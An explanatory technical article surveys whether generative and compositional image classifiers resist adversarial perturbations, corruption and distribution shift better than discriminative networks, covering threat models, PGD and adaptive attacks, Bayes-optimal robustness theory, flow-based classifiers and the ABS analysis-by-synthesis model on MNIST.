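# Are generative and compositional vision models more robust than discriminative networks?

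## Two ways to recognise an image, and what robustness means

Image classification is the task of giving a picture a label, such as "bus" or "7". Since about 2012 the usual tool for it has been the deep neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations with millions of weights that training adjusts to fit labelled examples. These networks do very well on benchmark collections of photographs, but they also fail in ways that people do not. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change to the pixels too faint for anyone to see. An adversarial example is an input like this one, which somebody has changed slightly and deliberately to make a model give the wrong answer. Fog, an unfamiliar camera or a bicycle parked in front of the object can cause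 similar errors without an attacker.

A model is robust to the extent that changes of this sort don't alter its answers. Two old ideas in computer vision seem likely to make models more robust. One is to model how an image arises, and the other is to represent objects by their parts. Researchers often combine the two, and they are easy to confuse.

### From image to label, and from label to image

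A computer stores an image x as a list of pixel values. A discriminative network outputs p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the image. Its training rewards only high probability on the right label, so if green grass is enough to pick out the cows in the training photographs, the network may come to rely on grass.

A generative classifier works in the opposite direction. It learns p(x|y), how likely this particular image would be if the label were y, and then obtains the label by Bayes' rule:

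p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the label y is, and p(x) is the total probability of the image x, which is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all labels.

Suppose a classifier tells 1s from 7s on forms where 80% of these digits are 1s. A new image shows an upright stroke with a short bar at the top. The model of 1s gives this image a probability of 0.002 and the model of 7s gives it 0.006, so the image is three times as likely if the digit is a 7. Multiplying by how common each digit is gives 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016 for the 1 and 0.006 × 0.2 = 0.0012 for the 7. Their sum, 0.0028, is p(x). Dividing each product by p(x) gives 57% for "1" and 43% for "7". A discriminative network would output these two percentages directly, but it would not output p(x).

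Real likelihoods are far smaller than these, since any one photograph competes with an astronomical number of others, and so practitioners work with logarithms. They also face the problem that an image depends on things nobody has recorded, such as the slant of a pen stroke or the pose of a car. These are latent variables: unobserved quantities, usually written z, from which a generative model produces an image. Computing the likelihood exactly would mean adding up over every possible z. Many models settle for the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood and stands in for it:

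log p(x|y) ≥ average of log p(x|z,y) − KL(q(z), p(z))

The average measures how well values of z drawn from a guessed distribution, q, reproduce the image. The second term, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, penalises q for straying from values that are typical under the model. Some systems use analysis by synthesis, which improves the guess separately for each image by searching for the shape, pose and class that would best regenerate it.

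### Objects made of parts

A compositional model represents an object or scene as reusable parts and the relations between them. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, describe the underlying assumption that structures in the world consist of simpler substructures, combined by grammar-like rules. Letters, for example, consist of strokes, and many letters share the same few strokes. Deep networks are sometimes called compositional too, but Yuille and Liu note that the sense is very different. Each layer takes the output of the layer below as its input, but no particular part of the network has to represent a wheel or where it belongs.

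The argument for modelling parts rests largely on the number of possible images. Yuille and Liu imagine a graphics program that draws a single object from 13 settings for camera, lighting, texture and so on. With 1,000 values for each setting, it can produce 10³⁹ different images, more than any training set will ever cover. A model that has learned the parts and the rules for combining them might handle combinations it has never seen. It can also "explain away" missing evidence. If one letter covers half of another, the model can attribute the missing half to the overlap and still use the visible half to recognise the letter.

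A model can have either property without the other.

| Model family | Generative? | Compositional? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional networks and vision transformers | No | No |
| One generative model per digit, with analysis by synthesis | Yes | No |
| Flow, diffusion and autoregressive classifiers | Yes | No |
| Standard capsule networks | Mostly no: training mainly rewards the right label | Yes |
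| Generative part models and 3D mesh models | Yes, often of network features instead of pixels | Yes |
| Probabilistic programs that draw scenes | Yes | Yes |

The third row lists the current large-scale generative classifiers, which *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) compares. Flows turn noise into images through reversible steps, diffusion models gradually remove noise from images, and autoregressive models predict an image one piece at a time. Capsule networks group their units into "capsules" that are meant to represent parts and wholes.

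The system in the fifth row, which Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) propose in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, is generative, but it generates the activity in a late layer of an ordinary network. If something corrupts the activity in the layers below, the generative part receives corrupted input.

### Kinds of robustness

A claim of robustness to attack means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add the attacker's goal, which may be any mistake at all or one particular wrong label. They also point out that without a threat model a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Most work limits the size of the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original,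 in one of three ways:

- An L-infinity bound limits the largest change to any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the standard limit is 8/255, according to the literature survey in *Auto-ART* (2026). All 3,072 values in an image may move, each by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
- An L2 bound limits the total Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker can spread it thinly or spend it in one place.
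- An L0 bound limits how many pixels change and puts no limit on how much.

A patch attack does not have to be invisible. The attacker can change a small region of the image in any way, such as with a sticker on a road sign, but cannot change anything outside it.

These bounds only roughly capture which changes leave the right answer the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that robustness within such a bound is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and that even this limited problem remains "largely unsolved to this day".

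Corruption, such as noise, motion blur, snow or heavy compression, degrades the whole image, while occlusion hides part of the object behind something else. Neither involves an attacker trying to fool the model. Researchers usually report average accuracy over many such images, which is a less demanding standard than worst-case accuracy.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) distinguish two forms of it in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. In domain shift, the source of the images changes. For example, a model learns to read tissue slides from three hospitals and then meets slides from a fourth, which stains them differently. In subgroup shift, the categories stay the same but a misleading association breaks down. A collection of celebrity portraits contains very few blond men, so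 a network that has to detect blond hair can do well overall by treating "man" as evidence against it. Average accuracy hides the resulting errors on blond men, but they show up in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

Although the A in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", the dataset contains unaltered photographs, chosen because a standard network misclassified them. It tests robustness to natural shift rather than to perturbation.

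### Why one kind need not bring another

Tramèr and Boneh illustrate the difficulty with a toy task in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label most of the time, and many weak features that are each very slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 in the direction of the label and noise of standard deviation 1. One weak feature alone is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

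An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.04 (an L-infinity attack) barely changes the strong feature but makes the weak ones lean the other way, so their sum points to the wrong label. An attacker who instead has a total budget of 2 to divide among the features (an L1 bound, on the sum of the absolute changes) can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum of the weak ones by only a negligible 2 out of 200. Relying on either kind of feature therefore protects a classifier against one attack and leaves it helpless against the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, averaged over the two attacks, every classifier errs at least half the time, so none does better than always giving the same answer. They prove nearly the same for L-infinity noise paired with small rotations and shifts. They acknowledge that real images are not this tidy, so the theorem shows that such conflicts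 can exist but not how often they do.

Robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shift differ for a simpler reason. Resistance to small perturbations concerns tiny neighbourhoods around particular images, and a slide from a new hospital lies far outside all of them. Good average accuracy on the new slides, in turn, doesn't show whether an attacker could find a misclassified neighbour of each one. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that even without an attacker, robustness to artificial changes and robustness to natural changes cannot safely be inferred from each other.

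### How an attack works, and what its failure proves

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient supplies the direction: it lists, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Under an L-infinity bound it goes like this:

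1. Start at a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value one small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project back: return any value that has strayed too far to the edge of the permitted range. With a limit of 8/255, a value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108.
5. Repeat, often for hundreds of steps, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

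Each round computes x′ ← Proj(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y))), where x′ is the current altered image, α is the step size and Proj is the projection in step 4. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it performs gradient ascent on the loss L.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the stated limits. If PGD fools a model on 400 images out of 1,000, its measured robust accuracy is at most 60%. The true worst-case figure may be much lower, because a better attack might succeed on some of the other 600. Testing with a particular attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

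The most common way to be misled is gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because the attack cannot find useful gradients, although adversarial examples exist nearby. For example, if a model first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues trace gradient masking to operations that have no proper gradient, randomness inside the model, and very long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. This matters for generative classifiers because many of them draw random samples or run a search for every image they label.

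Something is wrong with a robustness test if a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, works better than a white-box attack, which uses its weights, or if an attack that can change the image by any amount still fails on some images.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) argues that each defence needs its own attack, because an attack that defeats one defence may miss the weakness of another. This care is warranted, since *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

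A certified guarantee is a proof that no perturbation within a stated bound changes the answer on a given image. It therefore gives a lower bound on robustness, while attacks give an upper bound. The proof holds only for that image and that bound. For example, a certificate for L-infinity changes of 8/255 also covers L2 changes, but only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, which is less than the effect of turning a single black pixel dark grey.

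The main practical defence for discriminative networks is adversarial training: generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest,

min over weights of the average of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(x + δ, y) ],

in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The permitted changes appear in the formula itself, so the network learns to resist the attacks its designer chose and has no assurance against others. Any generative or compositional model that claims an advantage under attack has to beat this defence as well as the undefended network.

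Natural shift calls for a different yardstick. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare two imaginary models. The first scores 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones, the second 90% and 76%. The second wins on the shifted images, but only by a point, after starting ten points ahead. To separate robustness from plain accuracy they define effective robustness as

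ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on ordinary data),

where β is the shifted accuracy one would expect from ordinary models with the same ordinary accuracy. If the trend predicted 70% for the first model and 79% for the second, their scores would be +5 and −3 points. A high score alone is no recommendation, since a model can earn one while being poor on both kinds of data.

### Why people expected generative models to do better

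There are two informal arguments that generative classifiers are more robust. First, a discriminative network can stop learning once a few convenient cues separate the labels, whereas a generative classifier has to account for the whole image. Li and colleagues argue that this forces it to learn the object as well as background such as grass. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, express the same idea as a requirement that an image labelled "bus" actually contain the features of a bus. An attacker would then have to add those features, and the change would no longer be small. Second, a generative model can indicate that no label explains the image. Yuille and Liu also expect compositional models to be harder to fool because such models represent so much about the object, but they concede that any vision algorithm can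 be attacked.

The second part has a limitation, which the classifier of 1s and 7s illustrates. Suppose it is given a picture of a shoe, and the model of 1s assigns the picture a probability of 2 in a billion while the model of 7s assigns it 1 in 100 billion. Neither model fits the picture well, but Bayes' rule compares the labels only with each other, so it returns "1" with 99.9% confidence. The sign that something is wrong is that p(x) is more than a million times smaller than it was for the handwritten digit, but Bayes' rule divides p(x) out. Unless the designer also checks p(x), a generative classifier can be as confidently wrong about a shoe as any other network.

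## What comparing likelihoods can and cannot guarantee

The case for generative classifiers assumes that they model each class accurately. If the models were perfect, p(x|y) would be the true probability of every image under every label, and Bayes' rule would give the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on ordinary images. Whether it also resists small perturbations depends on how the images in each class vary.

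### If the likelihoods were exactly right

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a task small enough to work out by hand. Each image has 25 pixels and shows one vertical or one horizontal line, brighter than its background by 1. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in vertical images, say by 0.01, and darker by the same amount in horizontal ones. A classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right. Darkening each pixel of a vertical image by just over 0.01, an L2 change of about 0.05, is enough to fool it.

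A generative classifier can do much better. If both classes contain a little random noise of equal strength, comparing likelihoods amounts to finding the nearest clean image. Vertical and horizontal images are at least 2.8 apart, so the attacker must change an image by about 1.4, which means half erasing one line and half drawing another.

Now let the noise differ: a standard deviation of 0.001 per pixel in vertical images and 0.1 in horizontal ones. Take a clean vertical image and add faint grain with a total L2 size of δ. The log-odds in favour of "vertical" are then roughly

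400 + 115 − δ² / (2 × 0.001²).

The 400 comes from eight pixels that lie ten standard deviations from their expected values in a horizontal image, and the 115 comes from the vertical model concentrating its probability on a narrower range. The last term overtakes both once δ reaches 0.03, which is less than two steps per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. The line is still plainly vertical, but vertical images practically never contain that much noise, so a horizontal image with eight extreme pixels becomes the likelier explanation. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore labels the image horizontal, and the change needed to fool it is smaller than the change needed to fool a classifier that uses the sum of the pixels.

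In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) prove that both outcomes occur far beyond this toy example. If two classes are Gaussian (bell-curve) clouds with the same noise in every direction, and the distance d between their centres is large compared with the noise, the optimal classifier withstands any change smaller than d/2 on almost every image, regardless of the number of pixels. They extend the result to mixtures of factor analysers, which model a class as a patchwork of flat, low-dimensional pieces with a little noise around each. If all the pieces have the same spread and the same small noise, the optimal classifier is robust to changes up to half the smallest distance between pieces of different classes. But if one class has almost no variation in some direction, while the other varies in every direction, almost every image of the first class lies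 arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, so arbitrarily small changes can fool even a classifier that uses the true generative model.

To see what trained networks do when a robust optimum exists, Richardson and Weiss created realistic images with known likelihoods. They fitted one mixture to each of two classes of real images, then drew new images from the fitted mixtures. They did this for 12 pairs of classes of celebrity portraits and three pairs of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. In the symmetric version, every mixture component had the same noise. In the asymmetric version, each class also had one much noisier component. Fooling the optimal classifier of male and female faces took an average L2 change of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. On these faces, changes averaging below 1.5 were almost invisible.

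They then trained convolutional networks on all 15 symmetric datasets, and every network was accurate but vulnerable. For smiling against unsmiling faces, an average change of 0.86 fooled the network, while fooling the optimal classifier took 3.14. Wider networks, deeper networks and up to a million training images made no significant difference. Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one setting, where accuracy fell markedly. On the same data, it took an average change of 2.23 to fool a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, an older method that classifies an image by its similarity to selected training images.

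At least in these cases, the data did not make the networks' fragility unavoidable. The support vector machine may be less robust than its figure suggests, because a stronger attack might find smaller changes that fool it. On real CIFAR-10 photographs, it was again harder to fool than the networks, but it was also about 7% less accurate on average, and nobody knows how symmetric real photographs are.

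Even with perfect likelihoods, Bayes' rule minimises errors on unaltered images, not errors under attack. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) work out the best classifier under attack for two and three Gaussian classes. This classifier cannot label an image by comparing likelihoods at that point alone, because the images an attacker could reach from there also matter. Dobriban and colleagues also find a conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy that grows as one class becomes more common than another. The conflict need not be large. In many of the examples in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), the best boundary under attack lies close to the ordinary Bayes boundary.

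### A limit on every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from a different assumption and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They assume that a single smooth generator g turns d random latent variables z, each with a standard normal distribution, into an image g(z). In the simplest version of the smoothness assumption, changing z by a given amount changes the image by at most L times that amount.

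Any classifier of these images divides up the space of latent variables. The simplest division into equal halves uses only the sign of the first variable. The distance from z to the dividing plane is then the size of that one variable, which is below 2 for 95% of images however many variables there are. Meanwhile the typical length of z grows as √d. With 10,000 variables it is about 100, so a change of 2% usually carries z across the boundary. One might hope that a cleverer division would keep more images away from it, but a theorem of probability, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, rules this out. It follows that if no class takes up more than half of the images,

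share of images that a change of size η can flip ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L the right-hand side is 0.83. If L is 1 and the images are scaled to be about as long as z, a change of 20% of an image's length is enough with 100 latent variables, and 2% is enough with 10,000. The formula doesn't depend on the classifier, so it applies to discriminative networks, to the Bayes-optimal classifier and to people.

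Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on d and L. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with 100 latent variables to CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. The resulting bound implies that at least a quarter of images have an adversarial perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's length. For a uniformly mid-grey picture, that is a change of about 13 steps out of 255 in every pixel value, which is fairly noticeable. The networks they tested were far less robust than the bound allows. The corresponding perturbation size was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. On photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36% and the best network reached 1.4%. The theorem therefore allows classifiers many times more robust than these, and it does not explain why current networks are so easy to fool.

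The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for photographs. A generator that passes smoothly from horses to trucks must also produce the images in between, which real photo collections don't contain. If there is a gap between the classes, the theorem implies nothing about perturbations smaller than the gap, so it does not contradict Richardson and Weiss, whose robust classes have gaps between them. Fawzi and colleagues note that a generator with a different function for each class counts as non-smooth, and a generative classifier has that form.

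*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) reports an experiment in which the optimal classifier was known. On a sample image, this classifier failed at an L2 change of 22.6 with one latent variable, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred. The share of images that an attacker could push across the decision boundary fell to zero as the number of pixels grew relative to the number of latent variables. An image with many pixels can therefore be safe, provided that few latent variables generate it. Fawzi and colleagues argue that if people are hard to fool with small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of latent variables.

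### Nearly right is not enough

Nobody has the true likelihoods of photographs, and a model that approximates them very closely can still be much less robust than a classifier that used the true ones. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) construct such a case in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*.

In the construction, each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The distances and proportions here are chosen for convenience. Nearly all images of class A lie in a thin shell between 1 and 1.01 from the centre, and one in a thousand lies in the ball inside it. Nearly all images of class B lie much further out, and only one in a million lies in the inner ball. The right answer is therefore A in both the shell and the ball, so moving an image from one to the other does not fool the exact model.

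Suppose a model is exactly right about B but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell together. In so many dimensions, almost all of the volume is next to the surface, so the inner ball takes up only 1.01⁻³⁰⁷² of it, or about 5 parts in 10¹⁴. The model therefore gives the ball that probability under A, when the true probability is one in a thousand. It correctly gives the ball a probability of one in a million under B, so it rates B about 20 million times as likely as A there. An attacker can move almost any image of A inward by 0.01 and get a confident wrong answer. Checking whether p(x) is suspiciously low does not help, because the move raises p(x). Yet by the usual measure of the difference between distributions, this model is less than 0.02 bits per image away from the truth.

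Fetaya and colleagues chose this geometry to make the point, and the problem may be less severe with real data. Their example still rules out a general guarantee that a good enough likelihood makes a classifier robust.

### What a label is worth in bits

A more ordinary problem also comes from how generative models learn. Training usually maximises the likelihood of the data, which can be read as a code length because an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. At about 3 bits per value, a good model needs about 9,200 bits to record the image, while recording which of ten equally common classes it belongs to takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

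The quantity that training minimises splits accordingly:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x).

The image accounts for about 9,200 bits, and a model that ignores the label altogether needs only 3.3 more bits than one that predicts it perfectly. Predicting the texture of grass and fur 0.1% better saves 9 bits, nearly three times as much as predicting the class perfectly. A model can therefore achieve an excellent likelihood while having learned very little about what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

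The same imbalance affects classification. Errors in the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule only if they are the same under every label. If a model's log-likelihood for a cat image is too low under "cat" by 0.01 bits per value compared with "dog", the total error is about 31 bits, which multiplies the odds in favour of "dog" by almost two billion.

Fetaya and colleagues trained flow models, which compute likelihoods exactly, and the results fit this account. With plain likelihood training, their model classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Their best variant, which gave the label its own part of the latent variables and extra weight in training, reached 84.0% on CIFAR-10, still poor for that dataset. Its code length rose from 3.47 to 3.53 bits per value. This adds roughly 180 bits per image, more than fifty times the information in the label.

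They also tested whether a generative classifier could at least detect abnormal inputs. Their detector rejected any image whose likelihood was too low, and on CIFAR-10 the threshold was strict enough to reject a fifth of the genuine test photographs. They attacked the classifier and detector together, first with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Within an L2 distance of about 0.13 on CIFAR-10, it got past both on only 3% to 6% of images. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves step by step towards the original while the model's answer stays wrong. It succeeded on every image. When a gradient-free attack does so much better than a gradient-based one, it is a warning sign that the test is faulty, so the gradient attack's low success rate is not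 evidence of robustness.

On MNIST, at a much larger distance of 1.5, the boundary attack never evaded the detector, and the gradient attack evaded it on 14% to 17% of images. To find out why the datasets differ, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes in gradually changing proportions. On MNIST the blends quickly became unlikely, and every blend passed as a real image in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10 every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed, and the model assigned the blends a slightly higher likelihood on average than the photographs. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack could therefore move an image from one class to another without entering a region that the detector would reject.

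To test whether MNIST differed only because it is easier to classify, they made a dataset with its digits on top of grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits remained easy to read, and the model classified 98% of them correctly. But it found blends no less likely than real images, as on CIFAR-10. The problem thus comes from the amount of detail in an image that is unrelated to its label. They saw similar behaviour in an autoregressive model, so it is not limited to flows.

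### Giving the label more weight

An obvious reply is to make the label count for more during training. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, derive a way to do this from the information bottleneck, a principle that rewards a model for keeping information about the label and charges it for keeping information about the input. Their flow turns each image into a point in a latent space where every class has a centre. Training minimises

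−log p(x) − β log p(y|x),

where β sets the weight of the label. With β = 1 this is plain likelihood training, which pulls each image towards the centre of its own class but doesn't push it away from the others, so the centres tend to collapse together. A larger β supplies the push.

On CIFAR-10, the plain version got 61.75% of images wrong. The reweighted version got 10.27% wrong, against 6.51% for a comparable discriminative network. Ardizzone and colleagues had to set β to 3,072, the number of values in the image, which gives some idea of how weak the label's signal was. The reweighting worsened the likelihood from 4.81 to 5.25 bits per value. The model's confidence matched its actual accuracy better than the discriminative network's did, but they did not test it against adversarial attacks. Its samples for the class "frog" showed only textures, which suggests that it recognised frogs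 by texture alone and had not learned their shape, even though it modelled p(x|y).

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Its flow takes about twice as much computation to run as ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network. Its β is on a different scale but has the same role.

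| Model | Accuracy | Bits per value | Corruption error (lower is better) | Detection of corrupted images (50 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.3 | 98.5 | 67.9 |
| Flow, β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.1 | 92.5 | 73.6 |
| Flow, β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.4 | 86.8 | 65.9 |
| Flow, β = 32 | 76.2% | 22.7 | 83.1 | 55.8 |
| Flow, label term only | 76.3% | 47.0 | 83.4 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | 78.2 | – |

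As β rises, the flow comes within about a point of ResNet-50 in accuracy but becomes a poor generative model. At β = 8 it needs more than 8 bits to encode each pixel value, which is worse than a model that assigns every pixel value the same probability. Its ability to detect corrupted images, one of the main reasons for wanting p(x), eventually falls below chance. The best detector in the table, the flow with β = 2, is very uneven, scoring 94.8 on one kind of random noise and 30.9 on snow. None of the flows classifies corrupted images as well as ResNet-50.

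The problem persists in more recent models. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* describes a fine-tuning method that raises an image's likelihood under the right label and lowers it under wrong ones, each relative to a frozen copy of the original model. The method raised an autoregressive classifier's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.7% on a hundred ImageNet classes, which suggests that likelihood training had left much class information unused. Accuracy on sketches and on ImageNet-A fell slightly.

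Mackowiak and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on their flows. The attack still worked, but it needed perturbations roughly twice as large as for ResNet-50, and even larger ones when it also had to evade the detector. As a rough comparison, adversarial training made the perturbations in Fawzi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment ten times as large.

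## Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

The flow models of Fetaya and colleagues resisted attacks far better on MNIST, whose images contain little besides the digits, than on CIFAR-10. MNIST is therefore the easiest place for the idea to work. The best-known attempt is ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which Schott and colleagues introduced in 2018. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so turning two black pixels white is an L2 change of about 1.4.

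### Ten models and a search

ABS consists of ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Each has two neural networks that are trained together: an encoder that estimates the latent variables behind an image and a decoder that turns latent variables back into an image. Training raises the ELBO on images of a single digit, so the decoder for 4s learns to produce images of 4s. Each autoencoder has only eight latent variables to represent how handwritten versions of its digit vary, such as in slant and thickness.

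The encoder is an ordinary network, and an attacker could trick it into a bad guess. Schott and colleagues therefore use it only in training. To classify an image x, ABS runs a search for each of the ten digits:

1. Draw 8,000 random settings of the latent variables and compare the decoder's image for each setting with x.
2. Take the best setting and improve it with 50 gradient steps. These steps change the latent variables and leave the pixels and the network weights alone.
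3. Record the score of the final setting.

The score is a simplified ELBO,

ℓ(x) = C − ‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z),

where G(z) is the decoder's image, ‖G(z) − x‖ is its L2 distance from x, σ is the amount of pixel noise the model allows for, and C is a constant. K(z) is the ELBO's KL penalty. The digit with the highest score wins. In other words, ABS picks the digit whose decoder can draw the closest copy of the image, with a deduction if the copy needs unusual latent variables.

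Bayes' rule alone could make ABS as confident about a picture of a shoe as the classifier of 1s and 7s was. ABS avoids this by adding a small offset η to every digit's term:

p(y|x) = (exp(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αℓ_c) + η),

where α is a scaling factor and the sum runs over the ten digits. Schott and colleagues chose η so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits was 90%. That is the confidence ABS reports when the winning term is 80 times η and the other nine are negligible, since (80 + 1)/(80 + 10) = 0.9. If the best match for the shoe has a term of only a hundredth of η, the confidence is 1.01/10.01, or about 10%, which is no better than a guess among ten digits.

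To test this, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a model gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. For a plain convolutional network and an adversarially trained one, this produced unrecognisable images that the networks labelled with high confidence. ABS did not give such images high confidence. The same offset did not help ordinary networks, probably because their raw outputs need not reflect how well an image matches a digit. The offset never changes which digit the model ranks first, so it does not contribute to robust accuracy.

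### A bound from distances

Any robustness to small perturbations has to come from the scores themselves. The scores depend on Euclidean distance, which can change only slightly when the pixels change slightly, so a bound can be derived.

Leaving aside the penalty K, suppose an image lies at a distance of 2 from the closest image the correct decoder can generate, and 6 from the closest image any other decoder can generate. A perturbation of L2 size δ can raise the first distance to at most 2 + δ and lower the second to no less than 6 − δ. These are equal at δ = (6 − 2)/2 = 2, so no smaller perturbation can change the classification, whatever method the attacker uses.

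With the penalty included, the bound has to allow for a rival digit that matches the altered image using perfectly typical latent variables. Schott and colleagues derive the lowest score the true digit could fall to and the highest score a rival could reach. Setting the two equal gives a guaranteed L2 size of

ε = (d − r)/2 − σ²(K(z) − K₀)/(d + r),

where r is the distance to the true digit's copy, d is the distance to the closest image the rival can draw, and K₀ is the smallest possible penalty. If σ is 1 and K(z) exceeds K₀ by 4, the guarantee in the example shrinks from 2 to 2 − 4/8 = 1.5. The guarantee for an image is the smallest value over the nine rivals, or zero if that value is negative.

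The mean guarantee over the MNIST test set was 0.69, compared with 0.48 in an earlier result cited for a network of similar accuracy. A change of 0.69 is still small, since turning a single black pixel white is a larger change. For L-infinity changes, the median guarantee was only 0.06.

The guarantee also assumes that the search has found the closest image each rival can generate, so it is not quite a proof. If the search missed a closer one, the real d is smaller and the guarantee overstates the model's robustness. Schott and colleagues consider this a minor problem because eight latent variables are few enough to search thoroughly.

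### Attacking a model that runs a search

A mean guarantee of 0.69 does not show how ABS responds to larger perturbations, which only attacks can test. The usual gradient attacks do not apply directly to ABS, because it finds its answer through a search. Schott and colleagues recognised that this might give it an unfair advantage, so they assembled a broad set of other attacks.

Some of their attacks use only the model's final label, including the boundary attack, which Fetaya and colleagues also used, and the pointwise attack. The pointwise attack scatters black and white pixels over the image until the label changes, then restores the original pixels one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. Transfer attacks compute a perturbation on a different network, where gradients are available, and scale it up until ABS makes a mistake. Other attacks estimate the gradient by slightly changing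 one pixel at a time and measuring the effect on the output, which takes hundreds of complete classifications per PGD step.

They also designed an attack called latent descent specifically for ABS. It finds the wrong digit with the best score, takes the image generated by that digit's decoder, and blends 1% of it into the picture. It repeats this until the label changes, then shrinks the perturbation as far as possible.

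For each test image, the evaluation used the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly. The binarised models first round every pixel to black or white. The nearest-neighbour model copies the label of the most similar training image.

| Model | No attack | L2 up to 1.5 | L-infinity up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
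| Plain network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Plain network, binarised | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 53 | 22 | 34 |
| Network adversarially trained for L-infinity | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| ABS, binarised | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

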